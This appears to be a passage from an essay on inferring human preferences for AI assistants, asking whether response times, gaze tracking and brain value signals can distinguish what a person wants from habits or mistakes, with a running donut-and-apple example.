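Response times can also help when an observer has answers from many anonymous people. Suppose 70% of a group prefer answer A by 0.5 and 30% prefer answer B by 2. With a = 1, about 52% of the choices will favour A, although the group prefers B by 0.25 on average. The people who prefer B feel more strongly, so they decide faster, taking 0.48 seconds on average compared with 0.92 for the others. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that an observer can use this difference to recover the average preference, even if each person answers only once.

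Their proof requires everyone to be equally cautious, but the quick and careful donut eaters are not. On the data about choosing between money now and money later, their estimate was only slightly better than the estimate from choices alone. It scored about 0.998, compared with about 0.994, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the target's direction. The target was itself an average of estimates from each participant's choices.

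A test on judgements of language-model answers was less encouraging. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, ranked each rater's comparisons by speed and trained a model to infer larger differences in quality from faster choices. With simulated response times, the method matched the standard one using only 61 to 83% of the data. It performed poorly with real response times from a dataset of 227 crowdworkers. The workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which may have hidden any link between speed and strength. Agreement among four raters was a better guide to strength, and using it raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Recording response times takes almost no effort, but they seem informative only when the task is simple and people do nothing else while being timed.

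### Where people look

Eye-tracking can reveal another part of the process. In 2010, Krajbich and colleagues extended the drift-diffusion model so that the drift depends on which option the person is looking at. In a simple version, the model halves the value of the option the person isn't looking at.

Suppose a donut is worth 1 to someone and an apple 1.1, but the donut is at the front of the counter and gets 70% of their attention. Whichever snack they aren't looking at counts for half its value. While they look at the donut, the evidence drifts towards it at 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. While they look at the apple, it drifts towards the apple at 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. The average drift is 0.7 × 0.45 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.135 towards the donut, so they usually take the snack they value less. If they looked at both equally, the average drift would be 0.075 towards the apple. An observer who tracked their gaze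 and knew the discount for the unattended snack could correct for the effect of the display.

This correction assumes that attention distorts the person's values rather than expressing them. People may also look longer at what they already like, in which case correcting for gaze would remove part of the preference. Li and colleagues suggest a more modest use, detecting when participants aren't paying attention and discarding those response times.

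### A value signal in the brain

Brain recordings come closest to white-box access to a person. Imaging studies have repeatedly found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, rises with the value people place on food, money and other goods. This suggests that the brain represents the value of different things on something like a common scale, much as a reward function does.

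But researchers identified this signal by comparing brain activity with people's choices, ratings and bids, so their interpretation of it depends on behaviour. If they matched the signal to the choices of someone who takes donuts out of habit, they could mistake the habit for a value.

More than one signal in the brain could also be labelled a preference. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting" from "liking". Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine stop seeking food, but they still make the facial expressions that normally accompany a pleasant taste. Similarly, one signal in a smoker's brain might favour the next cigarette while another indicates little pleasure in it. Neuroscience can show that the two signals are separate, but deciding which one an assistant should serve requires a normative assumption.

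In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes looking for something more specific than a value signal, namely the marks people place on outcomes as better or worse when they imagine situations. He treats these marks as the raw material of preferences. A critic replies that a brain also models what other people consider better or worse, so an observer would have to work out whose preferences each mark belongs to. The critic expects most neuroscientists to say that their methods won't be good enough within ten years. Armstrong concedes that the neuroscience is mostly science fiction for now. The critic still calls this the most promising approach to value learning.

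### Can identical behaviour hide different wants?

Some argue that looking inside the decision process can help, and they compare a person to a program. Two programs can give the same output for every input but work quite differently inside, and some of those differences may concern what the program is for. A person might also have a desire that some internal fault keeps from ever affecting their actions or speech. Studying their brain might reveal this desire, which studying only their behaviour would miss.

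Sceptics question whether such a state counts as a desire. A want that wouldn't affect anything under any circumstances is hard to tell from a pretence or from no want at all. If the person would act on it once they stopped being afraid, their behaviour does differ from that of someone without it, and a complete policy would include the difference.

The disagreement partly depends on what "every situation" covers. If it includes repairing the loose wire, the two people would behave differently after the repair, and the sceptic can accept that they want different things. If it doesn't, their behaviour is identical, and only evidence from inside the brain can distinguish them. An assistant rarely needs to settle this, but it does need to know whether the person who keeps taking donuts is making a mistake. Internal evidence could help with that even if no two real people ever behave identically.

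### A finding that would settle the practical question

Researchers could test whether a brain signal separates wants from mistakes by giving people goals, as in the experiment with secret payments. They would first find a signal that tracks the payments in easy tasks and commit to a rule for reading it. Next they would train the participants until one response became a habit, tell them that this response now costs them money, and make them answer quickly. Many would make the habitual choice anyway. If the signal still ranked the better-paid option higher when a person chose the other one, it would show the person's goal despite the mistaken choice.

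The same rule would then have to work for new people and for desires that nobody assigned, such as the desire for food. Altering the signal should change what people pursue across unrelated tasks, while altering a part responsible for skill should change only how well they pursue it.

If a signal passed these tests, and ranked the apple higher even as the donut eater reached for a donut, an assistant would have good grounds for ordering the apple. It would still have to assume that this signal is what counts, but that assumption is short and people could discuss it openly. If the signal only followed the habit, or if different tasks relied on different signals that disagreed, the assistant would learn little more about this person's wants from a brain scan than from the record of snacks.
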